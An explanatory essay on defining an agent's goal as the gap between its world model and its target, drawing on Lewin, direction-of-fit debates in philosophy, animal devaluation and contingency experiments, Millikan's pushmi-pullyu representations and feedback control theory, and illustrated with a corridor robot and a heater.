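# Defining goals as the gap between an agent's world model and its desired states

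## What a definition of a goal has to explain

A goal is something an agent tries to bring about or maintain. Psychologists use goals to explain why people persist, philosophers use them to distinguish actions from mere movements, and computer scientists give them to planning programs and robots. They mostly agree on the easy cases, but much less on what a goal consists of. *Motives and Goals*, a chapter of Noba's online psychology textbook, gives a standard definition of a goal as the mental representation of a desired state. Another answer adds a representation of how the agent believes the world currently is, and explains action by the difference between the two. On this view, someone closes a window because they believe the room is colder than they want it to be.

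An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Its world model is whatever in the agent represents how things are and what its actions would lead to. *General agents need world models* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a predictive model of the environment that the agent has learned. The target is whatever in the agent represents how things are to be. *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) calls this a goal-model. A target can be a single state, a set of equally good states, or a probability distribution with more weight on what the agent wants more. The gap, sometimes called tension or discrepancy, is the difference between what the world model represents and the target.

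Rival definitions use four other terms. A preference relation ranks outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, from better to worse. A utility function gives each outcome a number, such that the agent ranks gambles by the average of these numbers. Reward is a number that a learning system receives at each step, and training pushes the system toward a large total over time. A policy is a rule that determines which action, or mix of actions, an agent takes in each situation.

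Goal-directedness is the property of aiming at a goal, and it comes in degrees. On a common description, a goal-directed agent represents a desired end state, compares it with its representation of the current state, and plans how to get from the current state to the desired one. This description usually also allows for implicit goal-directedness, where a system has no such representations but follows a policy that still makes its surroundings converge on some state.

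### Two strengths of the gap definition

The claim that goals are gaps has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, having a goal just means that an agent's world model differs from its desired state. In the weak version, the goal is the desired state, and the gap moves the agent to act.

The word "tension" comes from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, whose theory is close to the strong version. In Lewin (1951), *Field Theory in Social Science*, the intention to reach a goal corresponds to a tension in some system within the person, which stays above zero until the person reaches the goal and then drops to zero. As long as the tension lasts, a force pushes the person towards the goal. Lewin's colleague Maria Ovsiankina tested the idea by interrupting people in the middle of tasks. In about a hundred interruptions, people went back to the task about 80 per cent of the time. Bluma Zeigarnik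 found that people recalled unfinished tasks more often than finished ones, unless they had been able to complete the interrupted task later. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this memory result. Lewin took the findings as evidence against an older theory that an intention is just a learned link between a cue and an act.

They fit both the strong and the weak version, though, because a person who holds a standing target and notices that it is still unmet would go back to the task too. Lewin's wording is also more careful than the strong version, since the *intention* corresponds to the tension and G is the thing the person wants to reach.

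The two versions differ when the gap is zero. Many goals are to keep something as it is. The textbook chapter *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, distinguishes an achievement goal, which must be true in the final state, from a maintenance goal, which must be true in every state the agent passes through. Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith (2015), in *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals*, give the example of a Mars rover that must keep its battery at 30 per cent or more while it explores a rock and a canyon. An agent usually drops an achievement goal once it has achieved it. The rover keeps its battery goal until it has finished exploring, even when the battery is at 80 per cent or has just been recharged.

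If the goal is the gap, then a rover with a full battery has no battery goal. But Thangarajah and colleagues' rover can drive more slowly or skip some scientific targets so that its charge never falls below 30 per cent, which means the goal shapes what the rover does while the present gap is zero. Having no goal at full charge might be tolerable if the rover did nothing about its battery until the charge fell below that level. A maintenance goal of this kind is called reactive, and it suits the strong version well because there is nothing to do until a gap opens. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) writes an ordinary maintenance goal for a condition φ as □φ, "φ always holds", and a reactive one as □(¬φ → ◇φ), "whenever φ fails, φ holds again at some later point".

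A defender of the strong version can borrow a reply from Plato's *Symposium* (*Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 3*, 1925). Socrates argues there that desire requires a lack, and then asks how a healthy man can want to be healthy. He answers that the man wants to stay healthy, and does not yet have his future health. For the rover, the gap is then between the target and a forecast. Its battery is fine now, but at this speed it won't be by the time the rover reaches the canyon. This reply works as long as the forecast includes some risk of loss. If an agent is certain it will keep what it has, there is no gap even in the future, so under the strong version it no longer has that goal.

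That may be the right result. Lauria (2017), in *The 'Guise of the Ought-to-Be'*, defends what he calls the "death of desire principle", on which a desire for something ends once one represents that thing as already the case. His example is Sam, who announces that he wants to see Niagara Falls while he is looking at it. Sam may want to *keep* seeing the Falls, but that is another desire. Lauria traces the principle from Plato through Aquinas, Descartes and Locke to Sartre. Not everyone accepts it. Philosophers such as Graham Oddie, who take desiring something to be a matter of its seeming good, can reject it because the Falls may still seem good to Sam while he looks at them.

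The weaker version can handle the full battery, because the target stays the same whether or not there is a gap. But it must explain what makes something a target at all. An agent can represent a sunny beach in great detail without having the goal of being there. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues ran into this problem. They first defined a goal as a mental attitude that represents preferred ways for things to go, and then added that the agent must have chosen to put effort into bringing them about. On the weaker gap definition, the effort comes from the gap. A representation is a target if differences from it move the agent to act, so the gap is still part of the definition even though it is no longer the goal.

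### A robot in a corridor

A robot stands in cell 2 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It wants to be at its charger, which it believes is in cell 5, but someone has moved the charger to cell 1. Here "wants" and "believes" are shorthand for what the robot's target and world model contain. The robot sets off to the right. What is its goal?

If a goal is a desired state, the robot's goal is to be at the charger. Strictly, the goal is a large set of states, because it includes every state in which the robot is at the charger, whatever the room temperature or time of day. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, define a goal as a set of equivalent world states that an agent desires to achieve by its own action. One could also describe the desired state as being in cell 5, and the robot's behaviour during the first three steps would fit either description.

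Under the preference definition, the robot's goal is a ranking of outcomes rather than a single state. The ranking places outcomes in which the robot is at the charger above those in which it isn't, and perhaps early arrival above late arrival.

Utility turns the ranking into numbers, say 1 for ending up at the charger and 0 for ending up anywhere else. The numbers matter when the robot is unsure where the charger is. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to cell 5 and 0.1 to cell 1, and has battery for only one trip. Going right is worth 0.9 on average and going left 0.1, so it goes right. The charger isn't in cell 5, but going right was still the best choice given the robot's beliefs and utilities.

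If the goal is to collect reward, we have to ask where the reward comes from. Suppose the robot receives one point for each step that ends at the charger, over a run of ten steps. A robot that goes left at once reaches the charger in one step and collects ten points. A robot that first walks to cell 5, finds nothing and walks back along the whole corridor reaches the charger in seven steps and collects four. The points depend on where the charger is, whatever the robot believes.

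The gap definition uses the robot's own map, which places the robot in cell 2 and the charger in cell 5, a gap of three cells. As the robot moves right, this gap shrinks from 3 to 0, while the robot's true distance from the charger grows from 1 to 4. A difference between two representations therefore explains the walk, and the real distance has no effect until the robot reaches cell 5 and its sensors register an empty floor. Then the world model changes and the gap opens again. On the strong version of the definition, the robot's goal was the gap itself, which shrank with every step, whereas on the weaker version the goal was always to be at the charger and only the gap changed.

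### What a definition should get right

A definition of a goal has to exclude some things. A stone that rolls into a valley ends up at the bottom from many different starting points, but hardly anyone would say that being at the bottom is its goal. Thermostats are a harder case, and careful thinkers disagree about them. Within an agent, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) distinguishes goals from desires, which may never affect behaviour, and from habits, which may not be rational. Rolf and Asada exclude a wish for sunny weather, because the agent can't bring it about, and mere improvement, because "more" doesn't specify a point at which the agent would be done. The textbook, however, counts using as little fuel as possible as a goal, which it calls a resource goal.

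A definition must also not exclude too much. Agents fail, act on false beliefs and sometimes aim at things they could never reach. The corridor robot has a goal even though it is walking the wrong way, and it would still have one if someone had taken the charger out of the building. Lauria uses La Fontaine's fable of the fox and the grapes to make a related point about desire, that there is something wrong in giving one up *only* because it is doomed to frustration. Unreachable goals are a problem for Rolf and Asada's requirement that the agent be able to achieve its goal, at least if this means that the goal must be achievable in the world. The requirement is more plausible if it means that the goal must be achievable according to the agent's world model. The agents that van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe may drop a goal when they judge it impossible, and an agent can mistake a possible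 goal for an impossible one or the reverse.

Having a goal is also different from being good at reaching it. A beginner and a grandmaster both play to win, and they differ mostly in what they know about chess. So counting successes alone would not measure goal-directedness. An agent can also reach its goal by accident. If a passer-by bumps the corridor robot into cell 1, the robot gets to the charger, but not because of its goal.

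A definition also has to distinguish goals that call for nearly the same behaviour, such as Abel and Ho's example of eating out less and cooking at home more. For the robot, being at the charger and being in cell 5 are such a pair. These feel like clearly different goals, and a definition should explain how they differ even during the three steps when the robot would do the same thing for either. One natural answer is that they differ in what the robot would do if it saw the charger somewhere else.

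That answer relies on prediction, which is much of the reason we talk about goals. If we know an agent's goal, we should be able to work out roughly what it will do in a situation where nobody has seen it before. Psychologists use this to separate goals from habits in animals. In a version that Abel and Ho describe, a rat learns to find water in a maze, and then the experimenters move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little new training, they count that as evidence that it represents a goal. If it keeps going there, it seems more likely to be acting out of habit. The moved charger is the same test, with the complication that the robot has to find out about the move before we can learn anything from its behaviour.

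The hardest goals for a definition to explain are those that nobody programmed. Rolf and Asada complained in 2014 that robot designers choose by hand both the variable a robot controls and the mechanism that selects its goal at any moment. We can find such a robot's goal by reading its design. Suppose instead that engineers train the corridor robot by reward, and that the charger is in cell 5 in every training run. The robot would have earned the same reward by going to the charger, going to cell 5, or going right until it hit the wall. We can't tell from the training record which of these it learned, and there may be no line of code that specifies it.

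## The two parts: a model of the world and a target

Suppose someone finds two numbers, 2 and 5, in the corridor robot's memory. One is the cell where the robot believes it is, and the other is the cell it is heading for. You can't tell which is which from the numbers alone. If 5 were the position and 2 the target, the robot should be walking left.

The gap between an agent's world model and its target can close from either side. The robot can walk to cell 5, or it can change its target from cell 5 to cell 2 and stay where it is. Both close the gap, but only walking looks like reaching a goal. The definition therefore needs two kinds of state, distinguished by how the agent treats a mismatch. The agent revises its world model to match the world, and it tries to change the world to match its target.

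### Direction of fit

Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1957 described a man shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record may end up identical. But if the man's shopping doesn't match his list, Anscombe says "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance" (quoted in Sobel and Copp, 2001, *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*). If the detective's record doesn't match the shopping, the mistake is in the record.

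Beliefs are like the record and desires are like the list. Mark Platts described, without endorsing, the idea that a belief should change when it doesn't match the world, while the world should change when it doesn't match a desire. The word "should" is awkward here because few people think the world is at fault whenever someone fails to get what they want.

Michael Smith (1994) replaced "should" with "tends to". On his account, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception that not p. A desire that p tends to survive the same perception, and disposes the person to bring p about. When the corridor robot finds no charger in cell 5, it deletes that entry from its map but keeps its target, so it looks elsewhere.

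This is a modern version of an idea of David Hume's. Hume contrasted desire with belief, which copies the world, and denied that a desire has any "representative quality". But under the gap definition, a target represents the desired state of the world. In terms of direction of fit, beliefs and desires both represent something, and they differ in what happens when the representation and the world disagree.

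The Humean theory of motivation builds on the distinction. Sinhababu states its core claim as being that action requires only two mental states, a desire and a means-end belief, which is a belief about what would help bring about the desired thing. As Law describes the view in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, a person may believe anything and still not act without a separate desire. Even with a perfect map, a robot has no reason to leave cell 2 unless it has a target. If it has a target but no map, it can at best wander.

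Sinhababu also claims that reasoning can change a desire only if its premises already include a desire. The robot can combine the goal "be at the charger" with the map entry "the charger is in cell 5" to derive the subgoal "be in cell 5". It could not derive the goal "be at the charger" from the map alone.

Smith argues for the Humean view by appealing to goals. To have a reason that motivates you is, among other things, to have a goal. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit, and only desires are states of that kind. Opponents mostly reject the last step because they think that believing something to be good can move a person without any desire. A bolder proposal is that desiring something is the same as believing it good, which would make the target one more entry in the world model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), David Lewis showed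 that a version of this proposal leads to inconsistencies in standard decision theory, because rational agents revise beliefs and desires in different ways. Defenders have since tried other formulations.

### Puddles, football fans and other problems

Smith's definition depends on the phrase "a perception with the content that not p". He can't write "the belief that not p", since he is trying to explain what a belief is. But a perception that falls short of belief often has no effect on what someone believes. Sobel and Copp give the example of the puddles that seem to lie on a hot, dry road. An experienced driver sees them and has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry, so the definition wrongly implies that the driver doesn't believe it. Smith could require the driver to take the appearance as evidence of water, but that would make the definition circular, because taking something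 as evidence already involves a belief about it.

Particular beliefs and desires also pose problems for Smith's test. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4 and no appearance would change his mind, yet this is surely a belief. Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but tends to stop when they start losing, so by Smith's test her desire behaves like a belief. Someone might answer that Sue really wants to be rooting for whichever team wins. Sobel and Copp reply that she can only satisfy that desire by wanting a particular team to win, so she still has the fragile desire.

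Another option is to return to "should" and state it more carefully, as *Changing direction on direction of fit* (Gregory, 2012) does. Its definition, as quoted in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* (Paar, 2025), is that a state is a desire that P if, when P is not the case, the state gives you a subjective reason to make P the case. This is close to the gap definition, except that the mismatch provides a reason, whereas for a psychologist like Lewin it produces a force. The definition also avoids the problem with the puddles, because it doesn't mention perception.

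Sobel and Copp had already raised a more general worry about such accounts. They think a state gives reasons *because* it is a desire, so giving reasons can't be what makes it one. They compare this to murder, which is wrong because of non-moral facts about the killing. Gregory's account is also hard to apply to a rat or a robot, whose internal states move it without obviously giving it reasons.

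I don't think the gap definition needs to win this argument.

The definition can identify the two parts together by their roles in one mechanism. Sensory evidence mostly changes the world model, the target mostly stays fixed, and the difference between them drives action. Sobel and Copp leave room for such an account if it gives beliefs and desires many roles, such as roles in inference, and doesn't rest on direction of fit alone. Sue remains a difficult case because her target changes with the evidence. But her desire determines whom she cheers for while it lasts, and a target may not need to be more stable than that.

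### Wishes, desires and intentions

Someone looks out at the rain and wishes for sunshine. Their world model contains rain and their target is sunshine, so there is a gap between the two. They do nothing about it because their world model contains no action that would change the weather.

The definition therefore needs a small change. A representation is a target if differences from it would move the agent to act if it knew of an action that would help. The wisher, for example, would presumably switch on a working weather machine if they had one. This is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held kind of theory of desire, on which desiring something means being disposed to take whatever actions you believe are likely to bring it about.

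No machine could help with some wishes, such as wanting pi to be a rational number or wanting never to have been born. A defender of the action-based theory can say that these are wishes rather than desires, or can insist that the disposition to act exists even here but sensible people never act on it. The first answer is more natural for the gap definition. Under that definition, a goal is a target that the agent sees some way to approach and tries to approach. A wish also involves a target and a gap, but the agent sees no way to close the gap.

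A disposition to act can also be present without any desire. Dennis Stampe's example is a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and gets so nervous that he serves in exactly that way. His belief brought about what it represents, but he didn't want to double fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau answer this case well by defining a desire by its function. A desire has the function of bringing about what it represents, whereas the player's belief did so by accident.

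Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, distinguishes intentions from desires. He can rationally want to play basketball and finish his paper today while knowing he can't do both, but it would be irrational to intend both. This is because intentions are parts of plans, and a plan helps us coordinate what we do only if we could carry out all of it in the world as we believe it to be. On this view, even a person's strongest desire is not yet an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) summarises Bratman's later work as saying that an intention controls conduct, tends to be kept without reconsideration, and serves as a starting point for reasoning about means. Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, replies that pairs of desires and beliefs can account for all of this.

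One of Bratman's examples helps to show where goals fit in this scheme. An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, guiding a missile towards a target with each hand. The player knows that the machines are linked and that hitting both targets is impossible, but trying for both is sensible because it improves the chance of hitting one. Since intending to hit both would be irrational, and the two attempts are exactly alike, Bratman concludes that the player does not intend to hit either target, only to try for each.

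But with each hand, the player is trying to close the gap between where a missile is and where the player wants it. So on the gap definition, the player has two goals that can't both be achieved. Goals in this sense are closer to what Bratman calls "guiding desires" than to intentions. Hugh McCann objected that Bratman ends up with too many states that resemble intentions. One alternative is to say that the player does intend both hits, and that the requirement for intentions to be consistent is sometimes overridden.

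### Changing one part at a time

If an animal has both a model and a target, an experimenter should be able to change one without changing the other. Psychologists have two standard procedures for this. Outcome devaluation changes what the animal wants, and contingency degradation changes what its actions bring about.

Adams and Dickinson reported the classic devaluation experiment in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the procedure. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, outside any test of lever pressing, the experimenters paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride for some of the rats, which made them ill. Other rats ate the pellets and were made ill at separate times. Back at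 the lever, the rats that had come to avoid the pellets pressed less.

The lever delivered nothing during this test. If it had still delivered pellets, a rat could have learned from scratch that pressing now led to something nasty. Without them, the rat had to combine what it knew about the lever with what it had since learned about the pellets. *Investigating habits* explains that a reflex linking the sight of a lever to a press includes no representation of the outcome, so a change in the outcome's value shouldn't affect it.

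In contingency degradation, the food stays as attractive as before. In the typical version, described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, an animal learns to press for a reward, the experimenters start presenting the same reward whether or not it presses, and it presses less. Researchers often use two actions so that they can compare each rat with itself. In *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior*, rats learned that two actions earned two different foods. Ten days of training then weakened one of these links, while both actions still earned their usual food. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports the same kind of procedure, in which one food also arrived without a response and the other came only after one.

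Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that an action has to pass both tests, one for desire and one for belief, and Dickinson and Bernard Balleine made the pair the usual definition of goal-directed action. If an animal passes only one test, a simpler explanation remains possible. An animal that passes only the devaluation test might press the lever because it reminds the animal of food it likes, without knowing that pressing produces the food. An animal that passes only the contingency test might be tracking how rewarding it is to press the lever without representing what the reward is.

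Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, gave the same mice a devaluation test and a close variant of the contingency test. Each mouse pressed a lever for drops of either a chocolate or a vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, which lasted two days for one group and seven for the other, the lever delivered drops at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds. To devalue the drink, the researchers let each mouse drink as much of its own flavour as it liked for 45 minutes, then counted its lever presses for ten minutes without reward. On another day, the mouse filled up on the other flavour before the test, to control for the effect of being full.

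Of the 27 mice, those with two days of training pressed much less after filling up on their own flavour (p < 0.0001). Those with seven days showed no significant difference (p = 0.63). The researchers also divided each mouse's presses on the devalued day by its total presses on both days. A mouse that pressed 10 times on the devalued day and 30 times on the other would score 0.25, and a mouse whose pressing was unaffected would score 0.5.

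For the other test, they reversed the rule. A drink now arrived by itself every 20 seconds, but any press restarted the clock, so a mouse got the most drinks by not pressing. This is harsher than ordinary degradation, where pressing has no effect on the drinks. Among the 26 mice in this test, the briefly trained ones cut back on pressing. The overtrained mice pressed significantly more than the briefly trained ones (p = 0.0019) and got fewer drinks as a result (p = 0.0002). They still pressed more a day later, when no drinks were available.

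A further experiment with 39 mice suggests that overtrained mice still had a goal. The researchers gave some of them a receptor that let a drug quieten the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier work had tied to habits, and injected the drug shortly before each test. With this region inhibited, overtrained mice pressed less for a devalued drink (p = 0.0145), and they also gave up pressing when pressing delayed the drink. The injection can't have taught them what the lever produced or how much they wanted it, so they must have had both the model and the target all along, while habit controlled their pressing. It is therefore more accurate to describe a particular action at a particular time as goal-directed than to describe the mouse that way.

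Long training doesn't turn every action into a habit either. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, 20 ordinary mice showed no significant response to devaluation after extended training (p = 0.17), while 15 mice of the BTBR strain did respond (p = 0.032). With groups this small, a significant result in one strain but not the other is only weak evidence that the strains differ.

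The desire half is complicated, because making a food unpleasant can reduce some of the actions an animal takes to get it and not others. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, to get sucrose. Half were then injected with lithium chloride immediately and half six hours later, a delay at which the injection had not put rats off sucrose in earlier work. The next day, with no sucrose available, the rats injected immediately did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In a follow-up experiment, every rat was injected immediately, and half tasted sucrose again before the test. Only the rats that had tasted it again did less of the first action.

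It seems that a rat may have to taste the sucrose again to find out that it no longer likes it. Until then, its old target keeps guiding the actions furthest from the food. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues similarly found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on unrewarded lever pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets while not hungry. Robert Rescorla did find an effect of illness without a second taste, but Balleine and colleagues note that his rats had one step fewer between the lever and the food. If they are right, a target can be out of date, just as a model of the world can, and experience can correct it. That makes the rat a little like Sue, whose desire also responded to evidence.

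The two tests would help show whether the reward-trained robot that always found its charger in cell 5 had learned only to go right. Moving the charger, and letting the robot see this, changes the result of going right. Filling the robot's battery from a portable pack changes the value of being at the charger. A robot that had learned only to go right would do so in both tests. Researchers can also probe an artificial network's internals for a world model and a target.

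### States that describe and direct at once

Some creatures may not have two separate parts to test. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), Millikan argued that the most basic representations describe the world and direct action at the same time. She named them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where the nectar is and sends them there. A hen's food call means both that there is food here and that her chicks should come. On Millikan's account, each signal is a single representation rather than a description with a command attached, so the chick runs over without combining a belief about food with a desire for it.

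Smith thought that a state with both directions of fit would be incoherent, since the same perception would have to both end the state and leave it in place. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that this confuses two contents. Someone moved to act by the belief that racism is wrong tries to reduce racism, not to make it stop being wrong. Similarly, the bee's dance describes nectar in a certain place and directs bees to go there. The bees can follow the direction and find no nectar, or get lost when the nectar is there.

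According to the lecture notes, this leaves Smith with an argument from simplicity: such states explain nothing that a belief and a separate desire wouldn't. That may be right about moral beliefs, but for bees and chicks simplicity favours Millikan, because she posits one state instead of two.

A creature that ran entirely on such signals would have no gap as defined here, because it would have no separate target to compare with its world model. A chick that had only the food call couldn't use the information about where food is once it stopped wanting food. To use one fact for several purposes, an agent has to be able to represent the fact without the command. Millikan regarded purely descriptive and purely directive representations as a later and more sophisticated development, which requires inference to recombine them. An overtrained lever press looks like a return to the simpler arrangement,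 with the lever playing the role of the food call.

Millikan thought that people have these double states too, including intentions. An intention to go to the shop directs me to the shop and also represents where I am going to be. This fits ordinary speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we usually express an intention by saying "I am going to do it", which sounds like a statement of belief, and "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds peculiar. Many philosophers hold that intending to do something involves believing you will do it, though others explain the evidence differently. Some theorists go further and treat desires in general as a kind of prediction.

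So the two-part picture applies only to agents that can change their beliefs and their desires independently, and perhaps only to some of what those agents do.

### When the goal decides what counts as a state

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) raise a different challenge in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. They accept that agents have models and targets but deny that the model comes first. They start from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. If you want a drink, various objects count as cups because you could drink from any of them, and they don't need to share any deeper similarity.

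Amir and colleagues apply this to the states an agent distinguishes. They call a sequence of observations and actions an experience, and define a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of experiences. Distributions that an agent with a given goal ranks equally belong to the same "telic state", from the Greek word for an end. Suppose there are six routes from your home to the park. If you only want to get to the park, the six routes form a single telic state, because you don't care which one you take. If you also want coffee on the way, they form two telic states, one for the routes that pass the café and one for the routes that don't.

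Standard accounts of learning by reward start with a fixed list of states and then attach rewards to them. Amir and colleagues think this is wrong for living agents, because there is typically no correct list of states independent of the agent's goal. For example, a person crossing a busy road needs to represent the pedestrian signal, while a person hailing a taxi needs to represent which cars are free. They think the descriptive and evaluative sides of a world model arise together from the goal.

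Their own mathematics keeps the two sides apart, however. The probability of an experience of two steps, with observations o₁ and o₂ and actions a₁ and a₂, is

e(o₁) × π(a₁ | o₁) × e(o₂ | o₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂).

Here π is the agent's policy and e is the environment, which gives the probability of each observation given what has happened so far. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of e and set aside the question of how it acquires one. But e describes the world and doesn't include the goal.

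If the café closes, e changes because a route that used to lead to coffee no longer does, but you still sort experiences into those with coffee and those without. If you stop wanting coffee and want to pass the duck pond instead, e stays the same and you sort the experiences differently. The first case is the contingency test and the second is the devaluation test. The formalism passes both because it represents the two changes separately.

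In an earlier paper, *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) acknowledge that the theory also takes for granted a ready-made set of possible observations and actions. They say this in a sense shifts the burden from explaining states to explaining sensory and motor representations, and suggest that goals may shape those as well.

The researchers also tested the idea on data from rats that chose between two wells of sucrose. They fitted a goal to each rat as a weighted mix of preferences for larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand side. The real rats had larger weights on amount and delay than simulated rats that chose at random, but not on the right-hand side. This is good evidence that the rats preferred more sucrose sooner, but much weaker evidence that they treated experiences with equal scores as the same state, because the researchers picked the three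 features in advance.

The theory implies that a world model serves some targets better than others. Suppose the corridor robot's map records only how many cells away the charger is, which is all the robot needs for its present goal. If its target changes to standing by the window, it can't compute a gap, because nothing in its map corresponds to a window. The two parts can vary separately, but an agent can only compare them if they represent the world in the same terms.

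## The gap as an error signal in feedback control

A room thermostat can compare its sensor reading with its setting because both are temperatures. When the reading is below the setting, the heater comes on. Engineers call this negative feedback. The device measures the result of its own action, and the difference between that result and the setting determines what it does next.

Feedback control is more than two thousand years old. *The Things We Do* introduces it with the water clock of Ktesibios, a Greek inventor in Alexandria. Such a clock needs a steady flow, but water leaves a full vessel faster than a nearly empty one, so Ktesibios had to keep the water in the vessel at a constant level. A toilet tank does the same with a float that shuts the inlet valve as the water rises.

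### A heater and an open window

Suppose a heater can vary its output rather than just switch on and off. Someone sets it to 20°C, which is the reference value. Every ten minutes a sensor measures the temperature (the sensed value), and a comparator subtracts this from the reference value to get the error. The heater then adds enough heat to warm the room by half the error. Anything else that changes the temperature, such as an open window, is a disturbance. If T is the temperature, r the reference value and d the effect of the disturbance, then

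next T = T + 0.5 × (r − T) + d.

The room starts at 16°C and loses no heat while the window is shut. At the start of the fourth cycle, someone opens the window, which cools the room by 1°C per cycle.

| Cycle | Sensed value | Error | Heater adds | Window removes | Next temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| 3 | 19 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 18.75 |
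| 5 | 18.75 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 1 | 18.38 |
| 6 | 18.38 | 1.63 | 0.81 | 1 | 18.19 |

With the window open, the temperature falls towards 18 and stays there. At 18 the error is 2, so the heater adds 1 degree per cycle, exactly as much as the open window removes. The loop measures only the temperature, so it would respond in the same way to a block of ice that cooled the room at the same rate.

This heater can't get back to 20 while the window is open, because at 20 there would be no error and so no heat. Engineers can remove the leftover error by making the output depend on the accumulated error as well. The output then rises until the error is gone and stays at that level. This is awkward for the strong version of the gap definition, on which the goal is the gap itself. The improved heater keeps heating to hold the room at 20 degrees when there is no present gap, although it needs a stored record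 of earlier gaps.

The loop also depends on the sensed temperature rather than the real one. If a lamp next to the sensor raises its reading by 3 degrees, the room settles at 17 with the window shut, and the error is zero. The corridor robot made a similar mistake when it walked to cell 5 although its charger was in cell 1.

### Purpose as the correction of errors

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used loops like this one to define purpose for both animals and machines. They called an action purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as an end state in which the object has a definite "correlation", in space or time, with something else. For example, a torpedo that homes in on a ship has the goal of hitting it.

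They didn't think every machine has a purpose. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement doesn't work towards any final condition. People can use a gun for a purpose, but reaching a goal isn't part of how it works, since they can also fire it at random.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that feedback corrects along the way. A snake's strike is too fast to qualify, because signals from its eyes probably couldn't reach its muscles in time to change the movement. A machine that steers towards a moving light does qualify, because it keeps receiving information about its error. Some teleological systems also predict. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, while an amoeba only follows what it is reacting to.

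According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends of things. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought scientists had rejected teleology mainly because it seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect. A feedback loop doesn't require this, because the present error causes the present correction.

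Rosenblueth and colleagues also compared feedback loops that fail with a disorder of human movement. If our heater could also cool the room, and changed the temperature by 2.5 times the error instead of half of it, an error of 4 degrees would become −6, then 9, then −13.5. Something similar happens when people with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, lift a glass of water to drink. The hand swings further and further from side to side as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movements. The case also supports their definition, because the way the movement fails shows that the patient is trying to drink.

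In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor pointed out that the paper defines behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, so a still object "behaves" if other objects move around it. He also noted that the paper's definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which it never defines. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* that hardly anything in their paper seemed to have escaped his objections.

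Better wording would fix those faults. Taylor's more serious worry was that it is hard to identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A heater brings the room to 20 degrees, but it also burns gas and dries out the wallpaper. We can still identify the temperature as its goal without mentioning what anyone wants from the heater. If someone opens a window, the heater burns more gas to keep the temperature up, whereas nothing in the loop keeps the gas consumption steady. The designer's intentions don't determine a machine's goal anyway. Rosenblueth and Wiener gave the example of a weapon whose own organisation directs it at innocent people, contrary to what its designer intended.

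### The empty mousehole

The 1943 definition has trouble with goals whose object doesn't exist or isn't there. Under that definition, a goal is a relation to another object, and signals from the goal guide the behaviour. In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. There is no mouse for the cat to be related to or to receive signals from. The same problem arises with people who have searched for the fountain of youth.

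*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) shows how hard it is to repair the definition using behaviour alone. Later theorists, such as Ernest Nagel, said that a goal-directed system reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different paths, and compensates for disturbances. But Scheffler's cat hasn't reached any outcome, and its crouching is as consistent with waiting for a bird as with waiting for a mouse.

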